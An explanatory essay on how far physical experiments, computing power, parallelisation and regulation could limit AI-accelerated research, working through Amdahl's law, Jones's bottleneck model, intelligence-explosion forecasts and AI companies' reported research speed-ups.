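A smaller sample can sometimes speed up a test. Heat and moisture spread through a material in a time proportional to the square of its thickness, so a sample a tenth as thick can respond a hundred times as fast. Heat also speeds up ageing, but an egg kept at 85°C for an hour cooks, so it doesn't show how an egg would spoil in a month at room temperature.

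Researchers can also stop a test early and predict the rest. In 2019 Severson and colleagues studied 124 lithium-ion cells that lasted between 150 and 2,300 charging cycles. Their model used data from the first 100 cycles to predict a cell's lifetime with an average error of about 9 percent. A year later, members of the same team combined early prediction with Bayesian optimisation and searched 224 fast-charging methods in 16 days, instead of the more than 500 days they estimated it would take to test every method to the end. The predictions worked because the new cells were the same type as the old ones and failed in similar ways. A car battery may behave differently because it spends most of its life parked and ages chemically even then.

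Quick tests also become less trustworthy when researchers use them to pick winners from a long list. Suppose that the true lifetimes of the candidates vary by 5 percent (one standard deviation) and the errors in the predictions by 9 percent. If both follow bell curves, the real share of a candidate's apparent advantage is on average

5²/(5² + 9²) = 24%

A battery that looks 20 percent better than average is then probably only about 5 percent better. Automated research could screen far more candidates, and the top results from a longer list would contain larger errors.

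A surrogate endpoint in medicine is an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. The amount of HIV in the blood is a good surrogate because the virus causes the disease, so regulators can approve HIV drugs after months instead of waiting for deaths. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were a poor surrogate, like cholesterol in the torcetrapib trial. Patients with irregular heartbeats died more often, so doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppressed the irregular beats. But the drugs could also trigger deadlier rhythms, and in a later trial that counted deaths, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

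### Can more thought replace experiments?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that a very intelligent AI would need far fewer experiments than people expect. In an online supplement, *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they accept that minds thinking a thousand times faster than people would not produce technology a thousand times faster, because they would have to wait for results. But they argue that such minds would look for ways to reduce the wait. These minds could find the answer in existing data, invent a quicker test or faster equipment, or run many unreliable tests in parallel. They could also combine several experiments and separate the results afterward, or build a device that works whichever theory is true.

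Some of these methods clearly work. Suppose that one of eight samples is contaminated and each test takes a week. Testing them one by one could take seven weeks. A researcher could instead number the samples from 0 to 7 in binary and mix three pools, one for each binary digit, containing the samples where that digit is 1. Testing all three pools at the same time identifies the contaminated sample in one week. If pools 1 and 3 are contaminated and pool 2 is not, it is sample 101, or number 5.

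Other methods have narrower uses. Running many unreliable tests helps only if their errors differ. Tests on a hundred overheated eggs, for example, would all produce the same wrong result. Building for every possibility is practical when there are only two. GPS engineers, for instance, prepared a satellite clock to run with or without a correction for relativity. With ten independent yes-or-no questions, a device would have to work in 1,024 cases.

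Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early because its researchers kept improving their methods. Faster equipment helped, but the project still took 13 years, and nobody could have worked out the sequence by reasoning alone.

Their main example is general relativity. They say Einstein's theory went eight years without a test on new data, until the 1919 eclipse, although careful thinkers could already tell it was right. The finished theory dates from 1915, and the eight years are counted from 1911, when Einstein predicted half the correct bending of starlight. He corrected the figure by further thought before anyone had measured it, which helps their case. The theory also explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859, with nothing adjusted to fit. Until then, the leading explanation had been an unseen planet, a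 reasonable guess because the same reasoning had led to the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers had searched for the planet for decades without finding it, so even here some of the evidence came from new observations.

Existing publications can also contain unnoticed hypotheses. King recounts that in 1986 Don Swanson connected two sets of papers that didn't cite each other and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose circulation in the cold. A small trial three years later supported the idea for patients with the primary form of the condition, but not for those whose symptoms came from another disease.

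*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much prior knowledge helps. It turns six published laboratory studies into tests in which AI agents choose experiments on a fixed budget. In one, agents search 604 candidate alloys for strongly magnetic ones. Choosing alloys close to a composition already recommended in the literature found 39 of the 60 best, whereas using the whole budget of 64 measurements on random alloys would find about six. But the good alloys lie in two separate regions, and the literature pointed to only one. Wen and Liu required agents to find both, and in 9 of 30 attempts the agent never reached the second. Across all six studies, the best agent, running GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 72 percent of its attempts. The benchmark can't show how often new measurements are necessary in general, because its designers deliberately blocked shortcuts that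 avoided them.

In the propylene search, the best of the first 120 catalysts were copper alone and copper mixed equally with palladium, silver or tin. These results pointed away from indium, which stood out only in later rounds, when the team tried traces of it. A better theory of catalysis might have predicted indium's effect, but the approximations chemists can feasibly compute are often too inaccurate to do so reliably.

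Einstein's later career shows what can happen when a theorist has too little data. He spent most of his last thirty years trying to unify gravity with electromagnetism and failed. Any complete theory would also have to include the two nuclear forces, which physicists were still discovering. They learned most of what they know about those forces from particle accelerators built after his death. Missing data may not be the whole explanation, since Einstein also distrusted quantum mechanics, but he would have lacked those measurements even if he had accepted it.

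## By how much could these limits slow automated research?

Amodei suggests thinking about intelligence the way economists think about labour or land. An air force needs planes as well as pilots, so once every plane has a pilot, training more pilots achieves little. Similarly, the "marginal returns to intelligence", the extra progress that extra intelligence brings, depend on what else a research project needs.

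He lists five things that could hold research back when intelligence is plentiful. Cells, animals and machinery respond at their own speed. The necessary data may not exist. Some systems are too chaotic or complicated for anyone to work out. People slow research down through laws and habits, sometimes for good reasons. And physical laws set absolute limits, for example on how many transistors fit on a chip.

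Amodei's list contains no numbers. Attempts to add them give maximum speed-ups from 1.4 times to more than 200 times, and much of the spread comes from a few assumptions that researchers have barely tested.

### Amdahl's law

The simplest estimate comes from computer engineering, where speeding up one part of a program often makes little difference to the whole. Suppose that a project takes one unit of time, and that AI can do a fraction *f* of the work *S* times as fast. That part now takes *f*/*S*, and the rest still takes 1 − *f*, so

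speed-up = 1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*S*)

This is Amdahl's law. The speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *f*), however large *S* becomes. If AI does 40 percent of the work 90 times as fast, the project goes 1.65 times as fast, and doing that 40 percent instantly would raise the speed-up only to 1.67.

Duraisamy applies the formula to whole fields. He supposes that AI could take over 90 percent of the work that limits progress in pure mathematics, which gives a maximum speed-up of 10 times. For commercial aviation he supposes only 30 percent, because manufacturers would still have to build prototypes, satisfy regulators and set up production lines. That gives a maximum of about 1.4 times. He chose both percentages as illustrations and did not measure them.

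Drug development has better figures. By the Eli Lilly estimates, making the design stages instantaneous would cut development time from 13.5 years to nine, a speed-up of 1.5 times. Eliminating the regulatory review as well would raise the speed-up to 1.8 times.

### Jones's model of bottlenecks

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much progress a fixed research budget can buy. In this model a project consists of many tasks, some done by people and others by machines, a category that covers microscopes and buildings as well as computers. The effect of AI depends on what share of the tasks machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how much a slow task holds back the rest. The bottleneck parameter θ measures the last of these. If *r* is the output of each task, the rate of progress is proportional to

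(average of *r*^θ)^(1/θ)

When θ is 1, this is an ordinary average, so great speed at one task makes up for slowness at another. As θ falls, the slowest tasks matter more. When θ is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is also how Amdahl's law combines the speeds of a program's parts. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) gives the example of a cancer project in which every task starts with a productivity of 1 and AI then makes half of them infinitely productive. The ordinary average becomes infinite, but the harmonic mean rises only to 2.

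American research organisations spend about two thirds of their budgets on labour, so Jones treats the other third as spending on machines. With θ at −1, making all those machines infinitely productive would multiply the rate of progress by 2.25. By Jones's formula, even making them only a hundred times as productive would multiply it by 2.04. But much of the money goes on buildings, materials and instruments that AI can't replace. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, it could multiply the rate of progress by at most 1.44.

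Progress can speed up far more if AI also takes over work that people do now. If infinitely productive machines did 90 percent of today's human tasks in addition to the tasks machines already do, progress could speed up by a factor of at most 225. The limit would be a factor of 4 if they took over only 25 percent. A tenfold speed-up, which Jones uses as the threshold for "transformative" AI, requires automating about half of the human tasks, no matter how intelligent the AI is.

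### What money can and can't speed up

If a third of a project's work becomes instantaneous, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.5 times, while Jones's model gives 2.25. The results differ because Jones's model moves the money saved to the remaining work. Suppose a laboratory spends $3 million a year, a third on computing and two thirds on experiments, and divides its time in the same proportions. If computing becomes free and instantaneous, each project takes two thirds as long, so the laboratory works 1.5 times as fast. It can also move the $1 million it spent on computing to experiments, raising their budget from $2 million to $3 million. If this 50% increase in budget makes the experiments run 50% faster, the total speed-up is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 times.

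In general, if the tasks that AI can't improve account for a fraction *q* of today's spending, the limit on the speedup is 1/*q* if the budget split stays the same and 1/*q*² if money can be moved to those tasks.

| What becomes free and instantaneous | Share of today's spending that remains | Limit if no money moves | Limit in Jones's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.2 times | 1.44 times |
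| All machine tasks | 2/3 | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 2 times | 4 times |
| Half of the machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 7/30 | 4.3 times | 18 times |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 15 times | 225 times |

The fourth case is probably closest to laboratory science. Jones doesn't give it, but it follows from the same formula. AI does nearly all the human work, while half of the machine spending still goes on instruments and buildings that work no better than before. These unimproved instruments and buildings alone cut the limit from 225 times to 18.

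Even the figure of 18 times holds only if spending more on a task makes it proportionally faster. A laboratory can buy more microscopes or hire more technicians, but it can't find out within a year whether a patient will survive for five. It can also run more experiments in parallel, but the gains diminish quickly. In the glue example, finishing ten times sooner took about a hundred times as many tests. The lower limits from Amdahl's law are therefore a better guide for projects that consist mostly of waiting.

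### How reliable are the assumptions?

The evidence for a θ of −1 comes mainly from teams of people. In 2019 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones compared the impact of papers and patents in hundreds of fields with the earlier records of the people who produced them. θ was negative in every field, and typically about −1, which means a team's impact was closer to that of its weaker members. But coauthors may not combine in the same way as the steps of a project. The differences between human researchers are also tiny compared with the improvements in machines that Jones wants to predict.

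The limit is very sensitive to θ. Its general formula is (1/*q*)^(1 − 1/θ). If 90 percent of human tasks were automated, the maximum speed-up would be 58 times with a θ of −2, instead of 225, and 3,375 times with a θ of −0.5. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from nearly the same spending figures as Jones, with labour at about 70 percent, but uses a formula equivalent to a θ of zero. Under that formula, a hundredfold increase in thinking multiplies research effort by 100^0.7, or about 25, before allowing for duplicated work, and there is no upper limit.

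Jones also argues from history that bottlenecks are strong. A computer takes about a minute to do a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economists don't seem to understand the economy thousands of times faster than before. Telescopes and microscopes improved on human eyesight just as dramatically, without a similar increase in the pace of discovery. These examples count against a θ close to 1, but nobody has a good measure of progress in economics or astronomy, so we can't use them to tell whether θ is −1 or −0.3.

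The share of tasks that only people can do may also shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which each 1 percent improvement in AI technology reduces that share by μ percent. If μ were 0.5, AI technology would have to improve fourfold to halve the share, and if μ were higher, the human bottleneck would disappear sooner. The model covers only thinking and leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

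The historical record suggests that such changes are powerful but slow. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the economists Charles Jones of Stanford and Tonetti (2026) estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, about 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. They project that economic growth will reach only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern, but will explode around 2060 if AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry. Both projections are rough, partly because the economists asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated, a step they call "heroic".

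Finally, the formulas treat thinking and experimenting as separate, although better thinking can reduce the number of experiments. Suppose a project takes four rounds, each with a week of thinking and a four-week experiment. If the thinking becomes instantaneous, the project shrinks from 20 weeks to 16, a speed-up of 1.25 times. If better ideas also cut the rounds to two, the project takes eight weeks, a speed-up of 2.5 times. Duraisamy acknowledges both problems, noting that the bottlenecks are connected and that their shares could change once AI passes some threshold.

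New machines can also create new work for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who observed that computers transformed important parts of particle physics but that people still do a large share of the important tasks.

### Can researchers find ways around the bottlenecks?

Amodei accepts that physical experiments would hold back a very intelligent AI at first, but expects it to find ways around them over time. He considers only physical laws completely fixed. The AI might, for example, invent a laboratory test that replaces animal experiments, build instruments that collect missing data, or help redesign the clinical trial system.

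In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought makes the economic version of this argument. If a factory suddenly doubles its workforce without buying equipment, the workers get in each other's way. After a few years, the managers have reorganised the factory to use the extra people, so estimates of θ over longer periods tend to be closer to zero. Davidson thinks fast AI systems could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. Reorganising a laboratory would take longer, because someone has to build the new equipment and check that it works.

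Davidson also points out that economists usually estimate θ from cases in which the ratio of workers to equipment changed only about twofold. Forecasts about AI apply those estimates to changes of a thousandfold or more. The data also describe what happens when a company hires more workers, not when its workers become much smarter or think faster. Jones's formula assumes that every task is necessary, but researchers often have several ways to reach a goal and need only one to work.

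This last argument is stronger for some goals than others. A materials scientist who can't make one battery material can try another with the same properties. Drug developers can also choose among many molecules, but they still have to give the one they choose to patients and wait for the results.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues instead that with a fixed lag of a few years, a century's worth of progress could still happen in a decade, only starting later. This is right for projects that don't depend on each other. If AI began sending ten times as many good drugs into eight-year trials, approvals would rise tenfold eight years later and stay there, provided there were enough volunteers. But if each trial had to build on the results of the one before, three trials would take 24 years.

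### Mathematics compared with laboratory science

If physical experiments are the main bottleneck, AI should speed up mathematics much more than chemistry or medicine. The events of 2026 fit this prediction. In November, as Tao reported, mathematicians working with AI proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, whose original version dates from 1859, and the result about infinite speeds in fluids. A computer can check every step of both proofs. By contrast, in the strictest recent test of predicted materials, chemists made one new compound for about every eleven attempts, and by October the FDA had approved no drug that AI discovered or designed.

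However, part of the gap is only a delay in seeing results. A mathematician can publish a proof as soon as it is finished, but at the usual pace, an excellent drug designed by AI today would not reach patients until the mid-2030s. Even a large speed-up in drug design since 2024 would therefore hardly show up in approvals yet.

AI systems may also be better at mathematics. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains that models learn mathematics and coding by making attempts and quickly finding out which succeed. In biology, the feedback often has to come from slower and noisier measurements. On this explanation, experiments hold back the AI's training as well as the research itself. If developers can train good laboratory judgement with less data, the gap could narrow even if experiments get no faster.

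The choice of examples also exaggerates the contrast. A few famous proofs don't show how much faster mathematics as a whole is progressing, and AI companies had worked hard on such problems. Nobody has measured whether mathematicians have reached Duraisamy's tenfold limit.

Comparing different stages of drug development avoids some of these problems. Insilico reported designing its lung drug in about a third of the usual time, but zasocitinib's last trials and review, which depend on patients, will have taken nearly the usual four years. This is only weak evidence that experiments are the bottleneck, because each comparison uses a single drug and the design time is Insilico's own figure.

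### Does AI research escape?

AI research runs its experiments on computers, so it doesn't need cells or patients. If AI systems can improve the methods for building AI, the improved systems can immediately start on the next improvement. This could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress in AI take months or less.

Chan and colleagues use a number *r*, the returns to research effort, to describe when AI progress would accelerate. Improvements in AI add research capacity, but each new improvement is harder to find. If *r* is above 1, the extra capacity outweighs the extra difficulty and progress accelerates. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the work, and nothing else slowed it down, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

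The time needed to train models may well slow automated research too. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so developers could produce at most four generations a year if each had to finish training before work on the next could begin. They can partly avoid this limit by improving a model after its main training or by making training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either can help.

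Most of the debate is about computing power. Researchers have to test their ideas, and large tests need many chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers' thinking and computing power. If the elasticity is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power, for instance through better-designed experiments. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress no matter how much thinking researchers do.

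The basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that when computing became 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers' wages, companies used about 2.6 percent more of it per employee. An alternative model instead used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest AI models. Those experiments have become more expensive as AI models have grown, and the estimated elasticity in this version was about zero. At that elasticity, adding researchers would be useless without also running more large experiments.

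Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points, one per company per year. They also had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training, which implies that the number of large experiments never changed. Their results can't settle the question, but they show the need to find out whether small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models.

Davidson thinks smaller experiments are often enough for AI research. The number of experiments near the size of the largest models has fallen sharply over the past decade, because those models grew faster than the supply of chips, yet progress in algorithms didn't slow down. Davidson also calculates how fast AI software could improve with unlimited thinking and a fixed number of chips, if the two matter equally today. The limit depends on θ, which is closer to zero when thinking can more easily replace computing power.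 It is twice today's pace when θ is −1, about 6 times when θ is −0.4, and 32 times when θ is −0.2. Estimates of θ from other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, but Davidson expects AI research to fall between −0.2 and 0, so computing power would become a serious bottleneck only after a great deal of progress.

One objection, from a reply to Davidson's post, is that these limits depend heavily on the starting point. A lone, slow programmer with today's chips could use the same formula to conclude that no number of colleagues would make AI research more than about four times as fast, which is obviously wrong. This makes low limits less convincing but doesn't show that there is no limit.

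Computing power and the difficulty of dividing up work both limit automated research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (from the research group Epoch AI), argues that standard forecasts assume researchers can always work in parallel. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try a change and see the result before they know what to change next. AI experiments also contain calculations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each one takes faster chips or better methods. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating each other's work.

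Trammell still expects automated research to bring much faster progress. If methods for dividing up the work improve as quickly as the AI workforce grows, the usual forecasts hold. If those methods improve more slowly, the explosion could come later, or growth could settle at a higher rate without accelerating further. Nobody knows which of these outcomes is most likely. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when adding agents stops helping.

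### What the AI companies report

AI companies report much larger increases in research activity than in the overall pace of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by August its research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. They were also running more experiments per person than at any time since records began in January 2025, though AI agents don't explain the whole increase because the company's supply of chips had grown too. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise less than these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

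Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the typical respondent said AI let them produce about four times as much, which Anthropic also considers somewhat too high. People must still review what the AI writes, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review has become the bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict.

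According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic estimated that, as of August, AI had made its AI research as a whole significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Chan and colleagues report that around the same time, AI was completing 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. If that 26 percent had become instantaneous and the rest had taken as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.35 times. The true figure could be higher, since AI also helps with the other 74 percent.

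For overall progress to double, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast, according to a guess in a note published by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at around 5 times. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the improvement it had observed, or a speedup of about 40 times if the staff's own estimates are right, which Redwood Research considers far too pessimistic.

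Under Davidson's formula, these estimates imply very different limits on progress. If thinking and computing power matter equally today, the estimate of 5 times corresponds to a θ of about −0.35, and progress with a fixed number of chips could become at most 7 times as fast. The estimate of 40 times corresponds to a θ of about −0.96 and a limit just above 2 times. METR's estimate of 3.5 times implies no limit. All three are guesses about the same quantity, which companies could measure directly by giving some teams more AI help and others more computing power.

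According to The Decoder, in the most extreme scenario Anthropic describes, AI builds its own successors and only computing power limits the pace. Adding computing power would still mean building chip factories, data centres and power supplies. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that making better chips involves physical work that nobody can speed up without limit, so self-improvement would slow once it depended on new hardware.

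An intelligence explosion would not by itself make other research equally fast. In Jones's model, AI that is a hundred times as productive at today's machine tasks delivers most of the possible gain, so making it a million times as productive would add little. A much more capable AI would help more if it could also take over new tasks, such as designing and running a robotic laboratory with little human help. Chan and colleagues warn that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technological progress, because experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time.
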